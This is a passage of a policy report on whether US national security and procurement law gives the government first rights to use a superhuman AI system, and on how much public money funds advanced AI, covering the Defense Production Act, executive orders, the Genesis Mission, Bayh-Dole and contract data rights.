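# Public funding of advanced AI and the state's legal claim to use a superhuman system first

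## What it would mean for a state to have first rights to an AI system

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and own most of the world's most capable AI models, and they choose their own customers. If one of them trained a superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work, would national security law let the US government use it before anyone else, keep it from others, or take it over? As of December 2026, no US statute appears to give the government a general first claim on such a system. Several laws give it partial powers, and officials have already used or threatened to use some of them against an AI company.

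The "no" in that answer is an inference, mostly from what lawmakers have proposed. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require developers of very large models to give the Department of Energy code, training data and other materials on request. The department would also draft options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely to arise. Senators would have little reason to write such a bill if the government could already demand these things. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also supports this inference. After the government restricted an Anthropic model in June 2026, the article found no clear answer to who may release, delay or modify a frontier model (one of the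 most capable models at a given time).

### Five kinds of first rights

"First rights" can mean any of five powers, and a government can hold one without the others. Suppose a company finished training a superhuman model last week, runs it in its own data centres, and has sold access to banks, drug makers and software firms.

The mildest power a state could have is priority in the queue. The company has too few chips to answer all its customers at once, so some must wait, and a government with priority gets its answers first. It uses the same product as other customers, under the same rules. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls this queue-jumping and considers the government's authority to do it well established under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry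 for national defense.

Early access means that the government can use a model before outside partners do. For example, a company that plans to open its model to partners in March might give it to government testers in February, so that they can check whether it can break into the software that runs power stations. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement of this kind. With a superhuman model, even a month of early access could be a large privilege, since an agency could spend that month finding software flaws that nobody else yet knows about.

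A government may also want to keep others from using the system, whether or not it has a use for it. If officials forbade the company to serve foreign nationals, for example, a drug maker in Canada would lose access to the model immediately. Export controls, which restrict sending goods and technology abroad or sharing them with foreigners, can have this effect.

Using a model on the government's own terms is different from using it first. Suppose a company's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with its model, forbids weapons that pick their targets without a human decision, and the government demands the model without that clause. The government could receive the model at the same time as other customers and still have something none of them can buy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought this from Anthropic in February 2026, when he threatened to invoke the Defense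 Production Act (DPA), according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026).

If the state bought or seized the whole company, that would settle most of these questions, because officials would decide who uses the model, for what, and what the company trains next. The US government would have to pay even if it seized the company, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Bloomberg Government put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026.

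A minority stake gives the government much less control. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes how the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A stake of that size in an AI company would not by itself give the government earlier access to the company's systems or change its usage policy. Lawfare also found no clear legal basis for such stakes in either the DPA or the industrial-base funding authority that the Department of Defense has cited.

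People often confuse these powers, especially in the case of the DPA. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how discussion of the law during the COVID-19 pandemic fed a belief that it exists to "nationalize" industry. A priority order changes whom a company serves first but not who owns it. The Cairo Review likewise treats formal seizure as the most extreme of many controls, most of which a government can impose while the company remains privately owned.

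### What there is to claim

A claim on "the AI" has to attach to something, and a trained model involves at least four things of very different kinds.

Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy compared with the cost of training, and the company still has the original. Computing capacity is different because two customers cannot use the same chip at the same moment. Any capacity the government takes is lost to somebody else, which is why priority in a queue is valuable.

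Staff knowledge is harder to acquire. Engineers know which training runs failed and why, how to diagnose a fault, and what to try next, and they have not written all of it down. The state can take over a lab's building and still lose half the researchers within a week. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that these labs are "fickle and temperamental beasts", unlike steel foundries. The Cairo Review raises a similar worry about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

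Developers replace their best models within months, so a right to today's model soon loses value unless it also covers later ones. The law is less clear about those later models. Rozenshtein distinguishes between demanding an existing model without its contractual restrictions and demanding that the company retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. In the first case, the government can argue that it wants the same weights on different terms, though Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is disputed whether the DPA lets the government compel a company to make something it does not already make.

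The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over an AI system's code, training data, weights and interface on request, along with detailed information about its training and architecture, or pay at least $1 million for each day of refusal. An engineer could copy or write down everything on this list. Because it leaves out data centres and staff, a government that received the full list could study the model, and perhaps run it, but would still need chips and a team able to build the next one.

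### Hosted access and the weights

Most customers of a leading commercial model have only hosted access, without access to the weights. They send requests over the internet, and servers controlled by the company or a cloud provider run the model and return answers. The company can filter requests, limit how many it accepts, replace the model with another version, or cut the customer off.

It became clear how complete that control is in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic had no reliable way to tell citizens from foreigners, so it switched the models off for customers worldwide and began restoring access only after the department lifted the controls on 30 June. If customers had held copies of the weights on their own machines, Anthropic could not have switched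 those copies off.

A company can use the same switch against a government customer. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, relaying a report from The New Stack, describes a public question session in early 2026 in which a developer questioned Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships. The developer asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would compel it to give the Department of Defense access to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches humans across most intellectual work) if the company built it. "No," she answered. "We control which models we deploy." Mulligan was describing her own company's contracts, and a government lawyer might read them differently. But her answer fits how hosted access works, since a customer who has bought access to one model has no technical means of reaching another that the company keeps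 on its own servers.

A government that holds the model's weights can run the model without the developer watching, train it further, remove safeguards, and keep using it after a dispute, since the developer cannot recall the copy. But it needs enough suitable chips and people who know how to operate the system, and its copy won't include improvements the developer makes after the handover. A government that wanted lasting independence from the company would therefore want the weights, but to have the best available model every month, it would also need the company's continued cooperation.

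A model that runs inside a secure government network falls between these cases. The state may own the computers while the developer still supplies updates and support, and the contract then sets out what each party may change or stop. Legal texts can leave the form of access open. The early-access clause of Executive Order 14409 refers to "access to covered frontier models", meaning models that meet a classified test of cyber capability, but does not specify whether the government receives a login or a copy. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly mentions the weights.

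### Statutes, orders and contracts

The force of a claim depends on the kind of legal document behind it. A statute, which is a law passed by Congress and normally signed by the president, can impose duties directly on private companies and set punishments for those that refuse. The DPA, for example, carries criminal penalties. A bill, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, imposes no duties unless Congress passes it.

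A Commerce Department regulation under the DPA lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. This rule could matter a good deal to an AI developer, and the department could amend it within the limits of the statute without a new vote in Congress.

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes executive orders as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch, each citing the authority behind it. One example is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs several cabinet secretaries to design, within 60 days, a framework that developers may choose to join. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and with whatever money Congress has provided. Another clause says the section on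 frontier models must not be read as permitting a mandatory licensing system.

Executive orders can bind companies when a statute authorizes them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required AI developers to report on their training activities and safety tests. Rozenshtein explains that Biden relied on the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Trump's order does not bind companies as Biden's did, because the two presidents chose to invoke different powers.

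A procurement contract is an agreement by which the government buys something, and it binds only the parties that signed it. If the government contracts for one model, it has no contractual right to a better one that the developer trains later, unless the contract provides for it. The government can bargain hard because it is a very large customer, but the company can refuse to sell.

Under the US Constitution, a president who acts against private property needs authority from Congress or from the Constitution itself. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. If a president ordered that the government get first use of any superhuman AI, government lawyers would have to identify the legal authority for the order. The company that owned the system could ask a court to block the order, which courts can sometimes do within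 days.

jhallard doubts that such details matter much, on the ground that a government with enough at stake can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. That is a fair point about Congress, which can pass a new statute when it wants one. It is weaker against a president acting alone, and existing law still governs the period before Congress acts, which with a superhuman AI might be the period that counts. The more practical worry is that a company may give in without a fight. Rozenshtein cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who observed that the mere availability of a possible power can be leverage enough. A government with a doubtful legal claim may therefore get what it wants anyway.

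### Superhuman AI as a legal category

US law has no settled category for a superhuman AI, although the government now uses a term that suggests one. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new term already had a specialised meaning. The change has had little legal effect so far. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, whose definition is broad enough to cover an email spam filter. Only Congress can change that statute. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new definition to him, without stating whether the public would see it.

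Members of Congress have proposed their own, differing definitions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these traits: long autonomous operation, performance that matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and a potential capacity to alter itself in ways that could escape human control. In September 2026, two progressive lawmakers, Sanders and Casar, proposed banning the technology altogether, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A model that exceeded humans across most domains but had no capacity to modify itself would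 meet the Sanders-Casar definition but not the Hawley-Blumenthal one. Both definitions would include some systems that only match human performance.

The missing definition gives a developer little protection, because the government's existing powers depend on other tests. Executive Order 14409 uses cyber capability as its test, so it might cover a specialised hacking model but not a model with superhuman mathematical ability. The Defense Production Act's priority power depends on what the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The act also does not require a product to be intelligent. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that on 22 October 2026 Trump invoked the act's financing provisions for crude oil.

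## How much public money goes into advanced AI

The US government lacks one obvious argument for using a superhuman AI first, which is that it paid for the system. Its agencies put about $4.2 billion into AI research in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), and probably almost none of it trained frontier models. Four technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026.

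Budget documents and press reports also contain much larger federal figures, such as $13.4 billion, $29.5 billion and $54.6 billion. Most of that money is for drones, or is money the president has requested but Congress has not provided.

### Research spending by agency

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the fullest public breakdown. This annual report from a White House body lists what each agency spends on computing research. NITRD, the programme behind the report, divides AI research into "core AI", which covers projects mainly about AI, and "AI crosscut", which covers projects that include some AI work but are mainly about something else, such as managing large medical datasets. The table below adds the two together.

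| Agency | Fiscal 2025, estimated ($ million) | Fiscal 2026, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 890 | 517 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 560 | 449 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 158 | 50 |
| Department of Agriculture | 111 | 99 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 86 | 82 |
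| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 56 | 54 |
| Other civilian agencies | 211 | 187 |
| **All civilian agencies** | **3,337** | **2,187** |
| Department of Defense, without DARPA | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA, the department's agency for high-risk research | 324 | 242 |
| **Total** | **4,191** | **2,823** |

Rounding makes some columns differ from their totals by a million dollars.

The health institutes lead only because the table counts crosscut projects, which make up more than three-quarters of their sum. They spent $289 million on core AI, less than the Department of Defense ($754 million, including DARPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) ($549 million) and the Department of Energy ($401 million). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) estimates total federal research and development at $192.2 billion for fiscal 2025,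 so AI made up about 2 percent.

The fiscal 2025 figures are amounts that Congress enacted. The fiscal 2026 figures are only what President Trump requested in May 2025, and they would have cut AI research funding by about a third. Congress mostly refused such cuts, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For example, Trump requested $3.9 billion for the whole NSF, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. AI research funding in fiscal 2026 was therefore probably closer to the 2025 level than to the request, although this is an inference from the agencies' overall budgets.

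The defense figures depend heavily on what counts as AI. For fiscal 2026 the department requested $636 million for AI research, by the council's count. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported that the department also requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", 21 times as much. The larger figure includes $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $1.7 billion for self-steering vessels. A drone may well use AI to navigate, but most of its price pays for the aircraft, and buying one gives the government no claim to a frontier model.

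### The request for fiscal 2027

The White House wants to concentrate a shrinking civilian science budget on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science in 2027, Scientific American reported. The money would come out of the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total research funding fell. The White House's budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026).

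The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models, matters more for first rights than its small budget suggests. An official who wants to know what a new model can do may well depend on its staff. According to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*, the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has asked for far more. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes requests for $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" (the details are classified), and $500 million for projects to speed up the use of AI across the department. These total $48.9 billion, more than fifty times what the department spent on AI research in fiscal 2025.

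The infrastructure money could give the government more leverage over AI companies by providing somewhere to run any model weights it obtained. Officials want to replace scattered chip clusters with a shared system that includes government-owned computing, regional centres and a "strategic training core". Contractors would own and operate some of the facilities, so the government would not directly control all of the capacity.

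Other documents give different figures for what may be the same plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes this as a programme for supercomputers and secure computing. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion procurement line labelled "sovereign AI". These sums probably overlap with the $46.0 billion, so adding them could count the same money two or three times.

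Drones are again a separate, larger item. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops them, would rise from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

### What Congress has provided

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027. Trump signed a stopgap on 2 September that funds agencies through 11 December (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*). By the end of November the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none. The three cover agriculture, military construction and veterans, and national security and the State Department (Legal 500, *Beyond The Midterms*, 2026). The House had not passed the main defense bill or the bills that fund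 the NSF and the Department of Energy. On 3 December, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still described the deadline as unresolved.

Another stopgap was the most likely outcome. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee that writes the Senate's spending bills, expected one to last until February or March. A stopgap normally continues existing funding levels, and Defence Blog found that the sovereign AI programme had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, so it would get nothing. Congress can add exceptions, and the White House sent a list of requests in November. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* and IBTimes UK highlighted requests for missile defense, submarines and NASA's Artemis programme, along with a provision on hemp.

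The AI request faces a second obstacle because the $48.9 billion is "mandatory" money, which Congress provides outside the annual spending bills. The administration wants to use budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had enacted none of the money for the AI Arsenal by 3 September. The department requested no ordinary, "discretionary" money for that initiative, so a House committee's defense bill that matches the discretionary request contains nothing for it.

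The prospects for reconciliation have since worsened. In late November CBS News reported that Senate Republicans were open to negotiating defense money with Democrats instead of passing it on a party-line vote. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Congress could still fund some of the AI plan, but it looks unlikely to provide the full amount in the form the department requested.

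The House has proposed cutting two civilian research budgets and slightly raising a third. The newsletter *Appropriations Update* reports House figures of $7 billion for the NSF, 20 percent below fiscal 2026, and $8.53 billion for the Department of Energy's Office of Science, slightly above fiscal 2026 but below the president's request of $9.5 billion. The American Institute of Physics reports that the House would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology about $1 billion, which is $160 million less than in 2026 but more than the president's request of $854 million. Each agency pays for its AI work out of its total, which also covers other work.

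### Grants, purchases, subsidies and loans

People who quote a single figure for public AI funding often add together money that does quite different things.

A research grant pays someone to investigate a question. If the NSF pays a university team to study why image-recognition systems fail in fog, the team will usually publish its findings, which the government, companies and anyone else can then use.

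When an agency buys an AI service, it is a customer. The Department of Defense did this on a large scale in July 2025, when it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of up to $200 million. A ceiling caps what the department may spend without committing it to spend anything close to that amount, so the agreements do not amount to $800 million of spending, as many people assume. The department commits money in instalments as it orders work, and it pays the company later. Under its OpenAI contract, it committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling, according to a notice published in June 2025. The department could add more later or stop, and seven months after the July announcement the defense secretary was threatening Anthropic.

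Subsidies for chips and energy help AI companies indirectly. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States, and the Department of Defense uses the Defense Production Act to subsidise some chip production. Factories that receive this money may make AI processors, but they may also make chips for cars and washing machines. Energy subsidies are even harder to assign to AI, because a new power plant supplies hospitals and homes as well as data centres.

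Government loans cost much less than the amount lent because borrowers have to repay them. The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Department of War calls its internal investment bank, has $200 billion of lending authority. The department has requested $20 billion in "credit subsidy" for that lending, which is roughly what the government expects the loans to cost after repayments. If it lends $100 and expects repayments worth $90 in today's money, the subsidy is $10. Some borrowers may make chips or other AI hardware, but the office also lends for other defense needs.

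Large AI companies receive tax relief without any agency choosing which projects to support. Under a law passed in July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the year it starts using the equipment. The deduction gives the government no say over how the company uses it. If a profitable company buys $1 billion of AI chips, the deduction cuts its tax bill that year by $210 million, at the 21 percent federal rate. Without the law, most of those savings would have come in later years, so the main benefit is getting the money sooner.

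The next table starts with the narrowest definition of federal AI funding and widens it one step at a time.

| Money included in the total | Added ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI research at civilian agencies | 1.6 | 1.6 | Research funding, fiscal 2025 |
| Civilian research that partly involves AI | 1.7 | 3.3 | Research funding, fiscal 2025 |
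| Defense AI research | 0.9 | 4.2 | Research funding, fiscal 2025 |
| Agreements with four AI developers | 0.8 | 5.0 | Ceilings set in 2025 |
| Defense request for AI infrastructure and projects | 48.9 | 53.9 | Request for fiscal 2027, not enacted |
| Defense request for drones and autonomy | 54.6 | 108.5 | Request for fiscal 2027, not enacted |
| CHIPS Act support for manufacturing | 39.0 | 147.5 | Subsidies over several years |
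| Defense lending authority | 200.0 | 347.5 | Maximum lending, mostly repayable |

The running total grows more than two-hundredfold, but its last line combines different years, enacted and requested money, and grants and loans, so it isn't a budget figure. It may also count some money twice, since the department draws on research funds for agreements with AI developers. The most useful figure for what Congress has provided for AI research in a single year is $4.2 billion.

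### How much pays for training frontier models

Probably almost none of that $4.2 billion pays for training frontier models. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The areas it lists are basic methods, security, datasets, technical standards, and how people and AI systems work together. A university laboratory with a $1 million grant might improve a training technique that OpenAI later adopts, but could not afford to train a competing model.

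Core AI research funding at the NSF, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons agency, came to about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Even if all of it had gone into frontier training, it would have equaled only about a quarter of 1 percent of the capital spending that the four companies planned for 2026. The amount spent on frontier training must be far lower, because the money also paid for all the agencies' other AI research.

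Government purchases may contribute a little to AI development. If the Department of Defense pays OpenAI for a prototype, OpenAI can spend any profit on its next model, as it can with profit from sales to a bank or a drug maker. The government would have helped pay for that model only as every other customer did, which is a weak basis for claiming the right to use it first.

The sovereign AI request could change this, because its "training core" might let the government train large models itself. The department would still need researchers who know how to train them, and the published description does not commit the department to building a frontier model.

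### Comparison with private money

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a total of $725 billion in 2026 on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets (Tom's Hardware, 2026), about 173 times federal AI research funding in fiscal 2025. Stanford University's AI Index puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025, about 68 times the federal figure. If Congress provided the full $48.9 billion for defense AI on top of the research money, the four companies' planned spending would be about 14 times the federal total.

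These ratios are rough because Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, all four companies build outside the United States, and capital spending leaves out the salaries of the engineers who train the models. The AI Index instead measures the money that investors put into AI companies. Some of those companies use it to rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which then build more data centres. Adding $285.9 billion to $725 billion would therefore count some of the same activity twice.

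Classified spending is the largest omission from the figures on public funding. The National Security Agency and IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, both take part in the programme behind the National Science and Technology Council's figures. But IARPA has no line in the spending tables, and the National Security Agency does not appear in the note on what the defense total includes. The Congressional Research Service also excludes classified funding from its defense figures.

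Secret budgets probably don't reverse the comparison. The government would have to be secretly spending about $68 billion a year on AI to bring the ratio of private to public spending down from 173 to 10. The published total for US intelligence is roughly $100 billion a year, which also covers satellites, analysts and much else. Classified money could easily double or triple the federal research figure, but the total would still be tiny beside private spending.

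A comparison of recent budgets also leaves out what the public paid for earlier. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and from the 1960s the agency now called DARPA supported the main university AI laboratories. Companies later built on that research and hired people whom public grants had helped to train. This earlier funding may be the government's best moral argument for a share in the results, but it does not by itself give the government a legal right to a model that a company trains today.

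The European Union and the United Kingdom have spent less from their central budgets. The European Commission says it spends about €1 billion a year on AI, although member states fund AI separately. In February 2025 it announced a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, but it expected most of the money to come from private investors. In its June 2025 spending review, the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan over several years.

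## The Genesis Mission and the rights that public funding buys

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the federal AI programme that most resembles a national project. It mainly applies AI to science, and its researchers use frontier models that private companies already built. When the government pays for research, it gets rights, sometimes broad ones, but only over what the public money paid for. Those rights give it a copy of a model's weights only if a contract or grant requires someone to hand them over.

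### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump created the mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up discovery in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, partly by training AI on scientific data the government has collected over decades. Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) instead cites the Apollo programme as the inspiration. Neither comparison has legal effect, and the order does not require companies to take part.

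The Department of Energy has to build a shared platform that connects supercomputers, datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Much of this equipment is at its 17 national laboratories. According to the department, one team of laboratory staff prepares scientific data for AI and another connects the computers.

The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing, and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. The department also had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that officials announced 26 challenges in February and had 33 by July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that officials presented the platform at a summit in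 July using a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The recording is weak evidence that the system was ready for everyday use.

The video also showed how the mission uses frontier models. A researcher picks an existing model from a menu, receives a digital key and sends requests to the model. This is hosted access, so the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the model.

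The mission does train some models. The order calls for "scientific foundation models", large models trained on data from a field such as chemistry, and requires the platform to support large-scale training. But it does not commit the department to building a general-purpose model that could compete with OpenAI's or Google's. The grants have gone to narrower work, including projects to simulate a fusion device, extract rare-earth elements and tune particle accelerators, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

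### Where its money comes from

An executive order cannot provide money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives each agency. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the first $320 million that December, from a tax law passed that summer and other existing appropriations. Some of it was probably not new. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says the department "recolored" the money. His breakdown includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme dating from 2001, and $16 million for a fusion experiment. A consortium for building AI models received $30 million.

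In July 2026 the department awarded about $250 million to 278 research teams, and in October it announced the further $159 million for the 12 larger projects.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure, which combines commitments from more than 15 agencies. Congress has not yet provided all of this money. For example, the Department of Defense promised over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027, for which it has no regular budget.

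The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected this, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for the mission's work across three of the department's offices. Until Congress agrees on a budget, the department's funding stays at fiscal 2026 levels. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

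### The $2.4 billion from companies

Companies have promised the mission more than Congress has. The White House announced the pledges in a fact sheet on 8 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists them by company. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Six smaller pledges bring the total to exactly $2.4 billion.

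Most of the $2.4 billion pledged to the Genesis Mission comes from chipmakers rather than AI developers. Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60 percent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for about a fifth. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the companies promised computing credits and software, not cash, and that the fact sheet gives no delivery period or method for valuing them. If Anthropic values its pledge at the prices it charges customers, the pledge will cost the company less than $150 million.

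In July the department had announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners. The two sums probably overlap, because in November FedScoop put the combined total at $2.5 billion.

Companies have commercial reasons to be generous. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consulting firm Thoughtworks, described the arrangement as an investment after which "the revenue will flow" (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A laboratory that spends two years building its experiments around one company's model may well later buy that model.

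These pledges give a government little basis for claiming first rights to a superhuman AI. It cannot claim to have paid for OpenAI's next model when OpenAI is the one contributing. Any rights would have to come from the agreements under which companies make their contributions.

### Inventions made with federal money

Trump's order left open who would own the mission's results. It required the department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, within existing law on federally funded research.

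The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 is the main law on patents from federally funded work. A university or small company may keep the patent on an invention it makes during that work, and later presidents extended this policy to many large companies. In return, the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention or have a contractor use it on its behalf. For large companies funded by the Department of Energy, older statutes give the government the patent itself unless the department waives its claim, which it often does.

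Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to invent a better way of training AI models, and patents it. OpenAI licenses the method and uses it to train a superhuman model at its own expense. The government may use the training method without paying, but it has no licence to OpenAI's model. A patent probably could not cover the model's weights, since they are a long list of numbers. Even where the government has a patent licence, it only has permission to use the invention, and OpenAI would not have to hand over the weights.

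Bayh-Dole also contains a "march-in" power. The agency that paid for the research can require the patent owner to license the invention to another applicant on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. It may do so if the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use, if health or safety needs are going unmet, if federal requirements for public use are not being met, or if the duty to manufacture in the United States has been breached. Petitioners have mostly asked agencies to use the power against expensive drugs, and in the act's first four decades no agency used it to force a licence.

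March-in would be a poor way to get access to a superhuman AI. An agency could let one of OpenAI's competitors use the university's training method, but the competitor would still have to train its own model. The government doesn't need march-in to use the method itself, because it already has a licence. Another statute lets the government use patented inventions even if they involved no federal money, and leaves the owner to sue for compensation.

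### Rights in software and data

Procurement rules bear more directly on a model's weights. Under the Department of Defense's standard contract clauses, the government's rights in specially developed software depend on who paid to develop it.

If the government paid for all of the software's development, the department gets "unlimited rights". It can use, change, copy and publish the software for any purpose, although the company usually keeps the copyright. If the company paid part of the cost, the department normally gets "government purpose rights" for five years and unlimited rights after that. During those five years, it may share the software with a contractor doing government work, but the contractor may not sell it commercially.

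The department gets much narrower rights to software that a company developed entirely at its own expense. If the software is a commercial product, the department normally accepts the same licence as other customers, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or does not meet the department's needs.

A right to use software has little value if the company never delivers the software, so a contract has to list what the company must hand over. Some contracts also let the department order other software produced under the contract, for up to three years after it has accepted the main deliverables.

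The clauses define computer software, technical data and databases, but model weights do not clearly fit any of these categories, so a careful government lawyer would name the weights in the contract. The administration has also been rewriting procurement rules since 2025, so the text of the particular contract matters more than any general description.

The government may generally obtain and use data produced under a research grant, which gives it a plausible claim to the weights of a model that a university trained entirely with grant money. Its position is stronger if national laboratory staff train a model on federal computers, because the weights are already on its machines.

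### Agreements with negotiated terms

Many of the government's dealings with AI companies fall outside these standard clauses. In a cooperative research and development agreement, which Executive Order 14363 names as one way to work with partners, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment or computing, but not money. The partner normally keeps inventions made by its own employees and gives the government a licence to use them. The agreement sets most of the other terms, including who may see the data.

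An "other transaction" agreement gives the two sides even more freedom. Congress lets certain agencies use these agreements for research and prototypes without following most procurement rules, and neither Bayh-Dole nor the standard software clauses apply automatically. The Department of Defense's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was an other transaction agreement.

The government could use that freedom to ask for the weights, early access to later models, or a guaranteed share of computing capacity. But a company that does not need the money can refuse, and the government may end up with fewer rights than it would have had under the standard clauses.

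The government has already bargained for computing power through a partnership that the Energy Department and AMD formed in October 2025 to build two supercomputers. Reuters' *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) reported that the companies would provide the machines, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. The deal gives the government computing power to run a model, but no claim to anything that AMD's customers train.

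### Three ways to pay for a model

If the Department of Defense wants a model that plans supply routes for troops, how it pays for the model determines what it can do with it.

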